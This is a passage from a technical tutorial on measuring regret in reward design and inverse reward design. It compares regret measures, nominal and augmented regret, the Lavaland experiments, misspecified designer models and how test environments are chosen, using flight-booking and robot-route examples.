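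Ranking two designers by proportional regret instead of absolute regret can also reverse their order. Suppose the flights differ by at most $1 in one environment and by up to $1,000 in another. The first designer's weights lose $1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, while the second designer's lose nothing in the first and $10 in the second. The first designer then has the lower mean absolute regret ($0.50 versus $5) but the higher mean proportional regret (0.5 versus 0.005).

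If the experimenter scores both environments with the same true reward, a dollar is worth the same in each, so the first designer did better and absolute regret is the right basis for comparison. Proportional regret is more useful when the experimenter draws a new w* for each test, because unrelated true rewards have no common scale.

### Probability-based regret

Even under a single reward function, the same difference in reward may be more serious in one situation than in another. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) argue in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* that designers rarely manage to avoid this in practice. They looked for moments when a simulated car drove badly because it had mispredicted other drivers, and scored its manoeuvres in hindsight with its own hand-tuned reward function. Their regret therefore measures the effect of bad predictions, not bad reward design, but an experimenter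 with a hidden true reward could use the same formula with w*.

Two of their scenes show the problem. In one, the car expects a stopped truck to pull away, changes lane and collides. In the other, it swerves sharply at an intersection to avoid traffic. The absolute regrets are 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, although Nakamura and colleagues judge the first decision to be much worse. They therefore convert rewards into probabilities with a softmax over the manoeuvres the car could have made:

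P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(a′))

Regret is then the probability of the best manoeuvre minus the probability of the one the car made. The collision has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34, so the collision ranks as the worse of the two, as intended.

However, the formula produces that order for an odd reason. Under a softmax, the probability of the chosen manoeuvre equals the probability of the best one multiplied by exp(−absolute regret). With an absolute regret above 11, that factor is about one in 90,000 or smaller. If the published formula produced these scores, then 0.56 and 0.34 are almost exactly the probabilities of the best manoeuvre in the two scenes. The collision scores higher because the car had fewer good alternatives there, and the severity of the crash barely affects the score. Someone could reasonably argue the opposite, that a bad choice is worse when the car had many good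 options.

The choice of measure also made little practical difference in Nakamura and colleagues' data. When they used each measure to select the worst 20 of 96 driving scenes, the two selections differed by one scene (95% overlap). Probability-based regret has a clearer advantage for robots whose planners have no reward function and choose trajectories by likelihood, but that doesn't help an experimenter who already has w*.

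The table below compares the four measures on flights A, B and C, where the program always buys A. Probability-based regret uses a softmax over true costs.

| Measure | Original | True cost × 10 | $20 added to every flight | A $108 daytime nonstop added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative (path error) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| Proportional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
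| Probability-based | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The added constant and the overpriced seat don't affect probability-based regret, but multiplying the true cost by ten raises it from 0.46 to almost its maximum. This regret also depends on how many good options there are. If the airline offered ten flights identical to B, each would have a probability of about 0.1, and the regret of buying A would fall to 0.06.

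Because the measure can't exceed the probability of the best option, it barely distinguishes a bad choice from a disastrous one. Nakamura and colleagues later retrained the car's prediction model, once on 20 random scenes and once on the 20 with the highest regret. On held-out scenes with high regret, both versions had an average regret of 0.016, but the collision cost was 7.2 for the first and 3.8 for the second. There were only three such scenes, so this is weak evidence, though it fits what the formula predicts.

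### Averages and worst cases

A reward function that loses $1 in each of 100 environments has the same mean regret as one that loses nothing in 99 of them and $100 in the other. Most people would want to know which one they had, and the mean alone can't distinguish them.

The retraining experiment gives a less extreme example. On the 3 held-out scenes with high regret, retraining on high-regret data cut average regret from 0.034 to 0.016. On the other 17, it stayed at 0.006. Averaged over all 20 scenes, regret fell by roughly a quarter, from about 0.010 to 0.0075, even though it fell by about half in the scenes where the car had been driving badly. Nakamura and colleagues avoided obscuring that larger improvement by reporting the two groups separately. They also divided collision cost by the number of video frames in which the car was in collision, to distinguish rare severe crashes from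 frequent light scrapes.

An average over designers can mislead in a similar way. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and computed the path error of each. The errors clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate by any amount, because many different weights led to nearly the same driving. The mean of such a distribution may fall between the clusters and match no designer's result, so a histogram is more informative.

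Everitt and colleagues use worst-case regret, the maximum regret over a class of environments. Their class also allows the true reward to vary, which matters when it is unknown. With a fixed w*, the experimenter only has to report the largest regret among the test environments.

There is a reasonable argument for using the mean. If w* expresses what a person wants, including how they feel about gambles, then Bowling and colleagues' conditions imply that the person cares about expected true reward. A $100 loss in one environment out of a hundred is then as bad as a $1 loss in all of them. If someone considers the $100 loss worse, w* evidently doesn't penalise large losses enough and needs to be changed.

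But this argument holds only if each test environment occurs as often in the experiment as it will in use. Designers seldom know those frequencies, and the worst case doesn't depend on them. The argument also requires a w* that penalizes disasters by the right amount, but experimenters usually pick a few simple weights for convenience. If either condition fails and some mistakes are irreversible, the mean alone is not enough.

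Worst-case regret is hard to estimate from a sample of environments. A failure that occurs in 1% of environments has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. The highest regret observed also tends to rise as the experimenter tests more environments, so a reward function can look worse in a study of 1,000 environments than in a study of 100 for that reason alone.

A high percentile is steadier than the maximum, so an experimenter who sorts 100 regrets and reports the 95th can compare it with the 95th percentile of a larger study. The percentile doesn't show how large the five regrets above it are, so it helps to report their mean as well. If the experimenter already suspects a rare failure, building an environment that contains it is more reliable than waiting for a random sample to produce one.

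### What to report

A regret figure applies only to the environments and options the experimenter used to compute it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a bound on regret for one set of available policies does not generally carry over to another. An accurate estimate of the weights does carry over, but low regret on one set doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, as Alice's perfect score in training shows.

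The limit on regret in the grass example has a general form, which explains why. Write φ* for the features of the best trajectory and φ̃ for those of the trajectory the optimiser chose. Since w̃ scores the chosen trajectory at least as high as the best one, w̃·(φ* − φ̃) cannot be positive. Subtracting it from the regret, w*·(φ* − φ̃), therefore gives an upper limit:

Regret ≤ (w* − w̃)·(φ* − φ̃)

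Alice's weights are wrong by 3 on the overnight feature and right on everything else. Flights A and B differ by one overnight leg, so her regret could not have exceeded 3. More generally, small errors in the weights keep regret small in any environment where the options' features don't differ too widely.

For other researchers to reproduce a regret figure, they need to know:

- the true weights, or the distribution they came from, and the features with their units;
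- how the experimenter generated the test environments, how many there were, and the random seeds;
- the starting state, the time limit and any discount on later rewards;
- the optimiser and its settings, with its regret when it optimises w* itself;
- the rule for ties and the tolerance for counting two scores as equal;
- the formula for regret, including any denominator and what happens when the denominator is zero;
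- the mean together with the maximum or a high percentile, and the number of designers.

The number of designers belongs on the list because testing 30 people in 100 environments each does not give 3,000 independent results. Each person's 100 regrets all come from the same weights. Publishing the absolute regret and the range for every environment would let readers calculate the proportional regret, or any average they prefer.

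Ratner and colleagues report that independent design led to 69.8% less regret on average than joint design. Rescaling w* doesn't change this percentage, because it multiplies both regrets by the same factor. But readers can't tell from the percentage whether the regret under joint design was large or trivial, and the paper gives no formula for regret that would help them find out.

Mindermann and colleagues come closer to the full list. Their appendix gives the number of test environments (100), the time limit (20 steps), the discount (none), the temperature that controls how random the policy is (0.5) and the range of the weights (−9 to 9). It also explains how they built each environment. For the flight task, they drew 20 features for each of 100 flights from a standard normal distribution. For the grid task, they scattered 20 objects over a 10×10 grid and turned each free cell into a wall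 with probability 0.3. But the appendix gives the number of planning iterations for the grid as 15 in one place and 20 in another, so someone repeating the experiment would need the code to know which they used.

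## Nominal and augmented regret

The flight program optimised Alice's formula exactly as she wrote it. But she had looked only at daytime flights, so the missing overnight term is no evidence that she likes flying at night. Inverse reward design builds this reasoning into the program, which infers a probability distribution over true rewards from the specified reward and the environments the designer considered. The regret of a reward function then depends on whether the program optimises it literally or first uses it to infer the true reward. Ratner and colleagues measured regret both ways because one of the two design methods they compared requires the inference.

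### One reward function or several

In joint design, the designer chooses one set of weights w̃ for all N training environments. This often takes many rounds of tuning, because a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment can break it in another. In independent design, the designer avoids this by choosing separate weights for each environment, w̃₁ to w̃_N. The robot needs a single reward function, so these N sets must then be combined.

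Averaging the weights doesn't work. In the grass example, a designer could write g = 10 for environment 1, where the robot should take the detour, and g = 0 for environment 2, where it should cross the grass. Each value produces the intended behaviour in its own environment, but their average, 5, sends the robot on the ten-step detour in environment 2. Ratner and colleagues instead treat each w̃ᵢ as evidence about w*, use inverse reward design to compute a posterior (the probability distribution over true rewards given that evidence), and have the robot optimise the posterior's mean.

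They compare the two methods on two measures:

| Measure | After joint design, the robot optimises | After independent design, the robot optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal regret | The specified reward, literally | The posterior mean |
| Augmented regret | The posterior mean | The posterior mean |

Engineers today usually write one reward function and let the robot optimise it. Nominal regret compares this practice with independent design, so it measures the practical effect of switching. But switching involves two changes, writing rewards separately and adding an inference step, and nominal regret can't separate their effects. For augmented regret, joint design uses the same inference step, so the two methods differ only in how the rewards are written.

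The grass example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose g is equally likely at the start to be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 or 10. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the inference keeps every value under which the robot's training behaviour is optimal and discards the rest. The true value is 1, and environment 3 is the test environment.

| Designer | g written | Regret if optimised literally | Values kept | Regret under their mean |
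|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, matches both displays | 1.5 | 1 | 1, 1.5 | 0 |
| Joint, matches only environment 1 | 3 | 1 | 3, 10 | 1 |
| Independent, matches both displays | 10 and 0 | – | 1, 1.5 | 0 |

Compared with the joint designer who wrote 1.5, the independent designer has one point less nominal regret but the same augmented regret, because the inference removes the difference. Compared with the joint designer who wrote 3, the independent designer has one point less regret on both measures, because joint design produced a reward that is wrong in environment 2 and the inference can't correct it.

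The inference uses a specified reward only through the behaviour it produces in training. Two designers who match every target therefore get the same posterior, whatever method and numbers they used. So apart from sampling noise in the computation, the two methods can differ in augmented regret only if they lead to different training behaviour. Ratner and colleagues' participants had lower regret on both measures with independent design, which suggests that working on one environment at a time made the targets easier to match.

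### Deriving the inference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with an assumption about designers: they are likely to write a reward function to the extent that it leads to high true reward in the training environment M̃. In Ratner and colleagues' version, the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) = exp(β · w*·φ(ξ(w̃, M̃))) / Z(w*)

The exponent contains the true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The number β describes how good the designer is. At β = 0, every reward function is equally likely, and as β grows, the designer almost always picks one whose training behaviour is best. Z(w*) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one:

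Z(w) = ∫ exp(β · w·φ(ξ(w′, M̃))) dw′

The integral covers every reward function w′ that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference. For each candidate w, the program multiplies the prior probability P(w) by the probability that a designer with those true weights would have written w̃:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(ξ(w̃, M̃))) / Z(w)

In Alice's training environment, she could buy a $6 flight with one stop or a $7 nonstop. Suppose the true penalty for a stop is either 0 or 5, with equal prior probability, and she could write only those two values. She writes 5, so the program buys the nonstop. If the true penalty is 5, the nonstop has a true cost of 7 and the one-stop flight 11, so with β = 1 she would write 5 with probability 0.98. If the true penalty is 0, the costs are 7 and 6, and she would write 5 with probability 0.27. The posterior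 probability that the true penalty is 5 is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.27), or about 0.79. With β = 3, it is 0.95.

Without Z, Alice's choice would leave the posterior at one half, because the nonstop costs 7 under either candidate and the two numerators are therefore equal. Z adds the comparison with her other options.

Neither training flight is overnight, so the overnight penalty does not affect the true cost of either one. The numerator and Z are the same for every candidate penalty, so the posterior equals the prior.

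Multiplying all the true weights by ten has the same effect on these probabilities as multiplying β by ten, so a published value of β means little without the scale of the weights.

### The normalising constant and the product over environments

Z is expensive because the integral runs over infinitely many reward functions, and evaluating the integrand for just one of them means solving a planning problem. Statisticians call such a distribution doubly intractable. Ratner and colleagues approximate Z by drawing K weight vectors at random from a unit hypercube, planning with each, and averaging:

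Ẑ(w) = (1/K) Σₖ exp(β · w·φ(ξ(wₖ, M̃)))

The sampled trajectories don't depend on the candidate w, so the planner only needs to compute them once. The Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability, then produces a sample of true rewards.

If none of the random weight vectors produces the behaviour that is best under w, the estimate of Z(w) tends to be too small, which makes w look more probable than it is. That may be why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding the candidate w itself to the sum helped, though this requires a new plan for every candidate. They call this version Sample-Z.

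The alternative, MaxEnt-Z, replaces the integral over reward functions with one over trajectories, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with w̃ in the training environment, records the features of the result, and proceeds as if an expert had given it β demonstrations with those features.

With several training environments, Ratner and colleagues multiply the likelihoods. For independent design,

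P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, Mᵢ)

For augmented joint design, the same w̃ takes the place of every w̃ᵢ.

Multiplying the likelihoods is justified for independent design if, given w*, the designer's choice in one environment does not affect the choice in another. A participant who leaves a slider where it was on the previous map breaks this assumption. For joint design, the formula treats one decision as N separate decisions that happened to agree. Ratner and colleagues describe the formula as a simple choice among possible models. Another option would be to use a single normalising constant for the whole set of environments, which could change the posterior and therefore the augmented regret of joint design.

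### How the prior affects regret

Since the training flights reveal nothing about the overnight penalty, the program's decision between flights A and B rests on the prior. Suppose it already knows the weights on price and stops. A then costs $6 plus the overnight penalty, and B costs $8. (C is more expensive than A whatever the penalty.)

| Equally likely penalties | Mean | Expected cost of A | Cost of B | Flight bought | Regret |
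|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | B | 0 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 4/3 | 7.33 | 8 | A | 1 |

Both priors include the true penalty, 3, and Alice wrote the same formula in both cases. Augmented regret therefore tests the prior as well as the designer. The nominal regret of independent design does too, because it also uses the posterior mean. An experimenter who knows w* could, even unintentionally, choose a prior that makes the inference look better. Fixing the prior before choosing w* guards against this, and recomputing regret under several priors shows how much the result depends on the prior.

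### Planning for the mean or for the worst case

For a linear reward, the trajectory with the highest expected reward is the one that is optimal under the average weights:

argmax over ξ of E[w·φ(ξ)] = argmax over ξ of E[w]·φ(ξ)

This makes the posterior mean easy to use, because the robot can run its ordinary planner on one set of weights. But the mean doesn't show how uncertain those weights are. The robot makes the same purchase whether the penalty is certainly 4/3 or could be 0, 1 or 3 with a mean of 4/3.

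Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went to some trouble to compute the uncertainty, so they used a planner that responds to it. They draw a set of weights {wᵢ} from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable member:

argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The possible penalties are 0, 1 and 3, so flight A could cost as much as 9, while B always costs 8. This cautious planner therefore buys B and has zero regret. If Alice didn't mind flying overnight, A would cost 6 and buying B would have a regret of 2.

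Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice of reference can reverse the decision even when the flights and the posterior stay the same. Suppose the program scores each flight by its extra cost compared with A. A then scores zero, while B is worse by 2 if the penalty is 0, so the program buys A. If it compares with B instead, A is worse by 1 if the penalty is 3, so the program buys B. Planning on the mean doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same features from every option doesn't change the ranking of expected rewards.

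Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average features of its behaviour in training, and a correction for the total reward available in the environment. The training features worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route much like its training routes. They expect the best reference point to vary from task to task. In the flight example, an agent using the training features compares every option with the daytime nonstop from training and buys B.

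They also had to decide whether to take the minimum over whole trajectories or separately at each time step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, since the assumed true reward can be different when the robot crosses grass than it is a moment later. It was also much more reliable. With finitely many weight samples, the trajectory version needs a single sample that penalises every dangerous terrain, whereas the stepwise version can use a different sample for each terrain.

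### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a grid version of the robot and lava example, which they named Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. A simulated designer that had never encountered lava supplied a reward function. The experiment compared a robot that optimised this function literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured the share of test runs in which each robot entered lava.

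There were four versions of the task:

- **Side effects.** The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, which is absent in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each report the terrain and always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and has no lava feature. The experimenters drew 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target and fitted a linear reward to them.
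- **Classifier features.** The robot first classifies each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward function puts weights on the classifier's output.

In the paper's bar chart, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, which is more impressive because the robot had no feature that identified lava. Many weight vectors over the 50 numbers fit the training behaviour equally well, and some of them penalise whatever lava looks like. The worst-case planner accounts for those vectors, so it tends to avoid lava.

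Classifier features made the task much harder for every method. The classifier has no category for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. It has a good chance of labelling at least one as target, and the literal robot then heads for that cell. Inverse reward design also does worse, because it works from the classifier's labels, which omit much of the evidence that a cell is unfamiliar.

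Like nominal regret, the comparison with the literal robot mixes two changes, because the robots that inferred a posterior also planned for the worst case. No condition planned on the posterior mean. In the side-effect version, training does not change the prior over the lava weight, so a robot planning on the mean would avoid lava only if the prior already penalised it on average. Worst-case planning therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, although it relies on the inference to identify where caution is needed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the results for those versions may be somewhat optimistic.

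The measure also leaves out the reward lost through caution. A robot that never moves never enters lava, and the measure doesn't penalize long detours or missed targets, as regret would. Everything new in Lavaland is dangerous, so a robot that avoids anything new does well there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they hope that robots will eventually ask the designer follow-up questions instead.

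### When the model of the designer is wrong

Real designers may not choose reward functions with the probabilities that inverse reward design assigns them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes instead that, given the true reward, the specified reward is independent of the environment. This is reasonable for a reward that a neural network learns from people's choices between outcomes, but less plausible for one that somebody tunes by watching a robot on five maps. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study said they worked by that kind of trial and error.

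Most research on wrong models of people concerns demonstrations, not written rewards. It is still relevant because the usual model of a demonstrator, called Boltzmann-rational, has the same exponential form, and because MaxEnt-Z turns a written reward into imaginary demonstrations. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the differences between the biases. One short-sighted simulated person walked towards a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. An algorithm that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the further reward couldn't be much better.

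The exponential form is at least a better starting point than assuming perfect optimality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no error, while the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that the Boltzmann-rational model can have any wrong value of β without harm. That result doesn't carry over to inverse reward design, because the proof assumes the algorithm sees the demonstrator's entire policy, while a designer supplies only one reward function per environment, or one in total. The example with the stop penalty shows how far β can move the posterior when there is so little evidence.

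The same paper finds, however, that for wide classes of models the algorithm may learn a badly wrong reward if it makes even slightly wrong assumptions about the environment's dynamics or how heavily the person discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three standard models of demonstrators is robust to small perturbations of behaviour.

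Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a negative result: when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a very large error in the inferred weights. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity, with a constant c), they obtain a bound:

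expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

A better model of people then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, by simulating biases such as short-sightedness and overestimating one's control over chance. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and inferred the landing pad's position from the program's behaviour. The error shrank steadily as the assumed model got closer to that behaviour.

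The optimistic bound from Hong and colleagues covers even wrong dynamics and wrong discounting, which the 2024 proofs showed to be so damaging. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that perfect data would identify a single true reward, while the 2024 proofs rely on the fact that many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Inverse reward design is meant for this second situation, so the bound doesn't apply to weights that training doesn't determine, such as the weight on lava.

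For those weights, however, the exact model of the designer hardly matters. If designers choose rewards only by how the resulting behaviour scores in training, a feature that never varies in training can't affect their choice, whatever β is and whether or not the probabilities are exponential. The posterior on that feature's weight therefore equals the prior, provided the weight is independent of the others under the prior.

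A correct record of the situations the designer considered does matter. Suppose the program wrongly assumes that Alice also looked at flights A and B. Her formula picks A, so the program now treats the missing overnight term as deliberate indifference. With β = 1, prior penalties of 0, 3 and 6, and half the available reward functions leading to each flight, the posterior mean penalty falls from 3 to 0.78. The program buys A, and regret rises from 0 to 1. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this type of mistake, where a robot misjudges the options a person had. In the extreme case, the robot treats the person's input as the worst possible under the true reward and updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

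Multiplying several likelihoods gives independent design a further weakness. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that if two sources conflict because the model of at least one is wrong, every candidate has a low likelihood under one source or the other. The posterior is then low everywhere before normalization, which can give high probability to candidates that fit neither source well. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour under each of the two rewards, mixes the trajectories in varying proportions, and infers a reward from each mixture. In the environment used for the inference, optimizing any reward in the resulting distribution earns at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two originals. Participants copying trajectories from a single w* should produce fewer conflicts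 than two unrelated sources, but one careless match could still distort the product.

Designers may also adapt to the inference. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who uses actions purely as signals to a robot. The pair can learn as fast as possible if they share a code, but can do arbitrarily badly otherwise. A participant who learned how the program interprets the sliders might start exaggerating the weights for emphasis, which the program would then misinterpret.

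### True rewards outside the hypothesis space

Bayesian inference cannot find the true reward if the prior gives it zero probability. If the program has no overnight feature, it represents A as a $6 nonstop and B as an $8 nonstop, and no weights that favour a lower price will lead it to buy B. Worst-case planning doesn't help, because it doesn't consider the possibility that a flight is overnight. Hadfield-Menell studies a related problem, in which a robot may deviate from a person's orders to serve that person better, and shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

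Linear features make such omissions more likely, but the method doesn't require a linear true reward. Mindermann and colleagues assume a linear specified reward because designers have to write it, but they require only that the space of true rewards allow Bayesian inference. A program could therefore consider true rewards with thresholds or interactions between features, though it would need more computation and a prior that is harder to choose.

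Giving the program rawer features is another partial remedy. In Lavaland, the 50 raw numbers could express rewards that penalise lava even though nobody had defined it, while the classifier's three categories excluded most of those rewards. But more candidate rewards mean more uncertainty, and a worst-case planner with enough candidates will avoid almost anything, because at least one of them will penalise it.

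Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a program that will work in new environments needs the true reward among its candidates, not just one that leads to the same behavior in training. Experimenters who use a hidden w* can check whether the candidates include it. They can also exclude it on purpose, for instance by deleting a feature from the program's version of the task, and measure how much the augmented regret rises.

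## Choosing the environments that test a reward function

Nominal and augmented regret both depend on the environments used to measure them, and the training environments are a poor choice. Designers adjust a reward function until the training behaviour looks right, so almost everyone who finishes has a training regret near zero, including people whose weights will fail when the environment changes.

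The remaining error can affect very few environments. In the grass example, the designer who matched both displays with g = 1.5 gave the direct route a penalty of 8.5 instead of 7, so the robot chooses the wrong route only when the detour's length falls between those two numbers. If the detour can have any even number of steps from 6 to 44, there are 20 possible environments, and only the one with the eight-step detour produces any regret, a loss of one point.

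### How well training scores predict test scores

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) begins with a robot that drives to a goal along smooth curves. Its reward has two features, path length and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and the user gives each a weight of 0.5. One estimate of these weights is (0.4, 0.6) and another is (0.6, 0.4). For one goal, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second has a regret of 0.52. When the goal moves, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none. Anyone who chose between the estimates using only the first goal would therefore pick the worse one for the second.

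To find out how common this is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested three tasks: the same robot with a third feature for closeness to people, a driving simulator with four features, and a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight. For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights, picked some as users' true weights and treated all 100 as possible estimates. They scored each estimate by its relative reward, which compares the true reward of the resulting trajectory with the best true reward available. They then correlated the scores in one training instance with those in other instances of the same task, and repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds.

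| Task | Mean linear correlation | Lowest and highest | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved-path robot | 0.44 | −0.50, 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Driving simulator | 0.48 | −0.57, 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Drink-serving arm | 0.80 | −0.21, 1.00 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that training scores predict test scores perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they don't predict them at all. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the results for the first two tasks weak. That seems too negative for the driving simulator, where training scores often ranked the estimates in roughly the right order, though they predicted the size of the loss badly. But the correlations vary widely in every task, and for some users and instances, the estimates that did better in training did worse in the test.

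Nobody tuned any weights in this experiment, and many of the random estimates do badly in training. Designers who have all matched the displays hardly differ in training regret, so training regret is probably an even worse predictor of which of them will do well elsewhere.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that if the weights aren't exactly right, there can be a test instance where the relative reward is arbitrarily close to zero, however high it was in training. This worst-case result doesn't show how often such instances occur, but it rules out any general guarantee based on training alone. They suggest using several test instances, possibly chosen to expose errors.

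### Random draws, hard cases and new features

The simplest test set is a random sample from a generator, a program that builds environments by varying things such as the positions of obstacles. If the generator produces each kind of environment as often as it will occur in use, mean regret on the sample estimates the average loss to expect. But a small sample often misses a fault that appears in few environments. Ten random draws from the 20 grass environments, with repeats allowed, have a 60% chance of missing the eight-step detour.

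An experimenter can instead pick environments that look hard, which works if those environments expose the designer's mistake. On the grass maps, the mistake shows only where the two routes are nearly equal. An experimenter might reasonably test the longest detours, since a wrong choice there wastes the most steps, but the designer's robot correctly takes the direct route on all of them.

The experimenter can also look for features that never varied in training, like the overnight leg in Alice's flights or the lava in Lavaland, and features that always varied together, like Lavaland's two sensors. Environments where those features vary independently can expose weights that training did not determine. The experimenter should report the regret from these environments separately, because the designer could only guess those weights.

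An experimenter who knows w* can also compute regret in every available environment and find the one where it is largest. Designers and people working on real tasks don't know w*, so they can't do this. It is still possible to collect the reward functions that would explain the designer's choices so far and look for an environment where they lead to different behaviour. Suppose only g = 1 and g = 1.5 remain after the displays so far. They lead to the same behaviour in 19 of the 20 grass environments and differ only in the one with the eight-step detour, so that is the one to show the designer next.

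### What second-best behaviour reveals

A program can sometimes decide between candidate reward functions without a new environment, by using questions about suboptimal behaviour. Suppose Alice's training environment had offered these three flights, and the program has learned that she would pay $5 to avoid a stop but not whether her overnight penalty is 0 or 3.

| Flight | True cost if the penalty is 0 | True cost if the penalty is 3 |
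|---|---|---|
| $7, nonstop, overnight | 7 | 10 |
| $6, one stop, overnight | 11 | 14 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | 13 | 13 |

The nonstop flight is best in both columns, so the program can't infer anything about the penalty when Alice writes a formula that selects it. The second-best flight does depend on the penalty. To find out which of the other flights she prefers, the program can offer her two formulas that ignore stops. One counts only the price and selects the $6 flight. The other adds $3 for an overnight leg and selects the $8 flight. If Alice picks the second formula, her penalty must be more than 2, which is the information the program needs to choose B over A in the earlier test.

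Active Inverse Reward Design, the method that Mindermann and colleagues propose, turns reward design into a series of questions, called queries, for the designer to answer. After each answer, inverse reward design updates the probabilities of the possible true rewards. Comparing N reward functions in pairs can eventually reveal the designer's complete ranking, which is one of N! possibilities, whereas a single choice among them has at most N possible answers. For five reward functions, that is 120 possible rankings instead of five possible answers.

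The program chooses the query with the highest expected information gain:

Information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the program can't predict the designer's answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, so the program avoids queries the designer would answer almost at random. If Alice always answers correctly and both penalties are equally likely, the program gains one bit of information from the query about the two formulas and none from asking her to choose from all possible formulas.

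Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with a simulated designer on the flight task and the 10×10 grid. In each experiment, the program made 20 queries about a single training environment. After every query, it planned with the posterior mean in the unseen environments, and the researchers recorded the regret. Offering all the reward functions at once worked best on the first query, since it quickly identified the best training behaviour. But small, randomly chosen queries led to lower regret in the unseen environments after as few as five queries. Choosing the queries for information gain reduced regret further. Building each query one reward function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

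Another kind of query fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one or a few, much like the sliders in Ratner and colleagues' experiment. These queries worked even when the true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features and the designer could write only linear formulas. When the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became certain about the true reward but still had high test regret, so a program's certainty can't replace measuring regret.

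These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed (β = 0.5), and larger queries were no harder for it to answer, which Mindermann and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method also can't learn about a feature missing from the training environment. They hoped to address this by designing the environments too.

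### Environments that divide the candidates

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, took that step. In their method, the designer writes a reward function for a few environments, and the program infers a distribution over true rewards and proposes another environment. The designer then revises the reward function to work there as well (joint design) or writes one for the new environment alone (independent design). The program proposes whichever environment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most:

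Gain(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's answer in M)]

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway, with two other cars and two traffic cones in the way. The reward has six features, including distance from other cars, effort at the controls and closeness to the target lane. Varying the starting positions gives about 274,000 development environments, far more than a designer could examine. Computing the gain for all of them would take too long, so the program samples 64 and evaluates those using 500 candidate reward functions. To save more time, it also assumes that the designer would answer with the true weights. Each proposal takes about four minutes.

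The researchers compared this method with proposing environments at random and with proposing the most difficult ones. Their difficulty score is the sum of the inverse distances to each car and cone, so crowded scenes score high. They chose a true reward, simulated a designer who knew it, and ran nine rounds. At each stage they measured proportional regret, which they call relative regret, on 500 environments from a separate deployment set.

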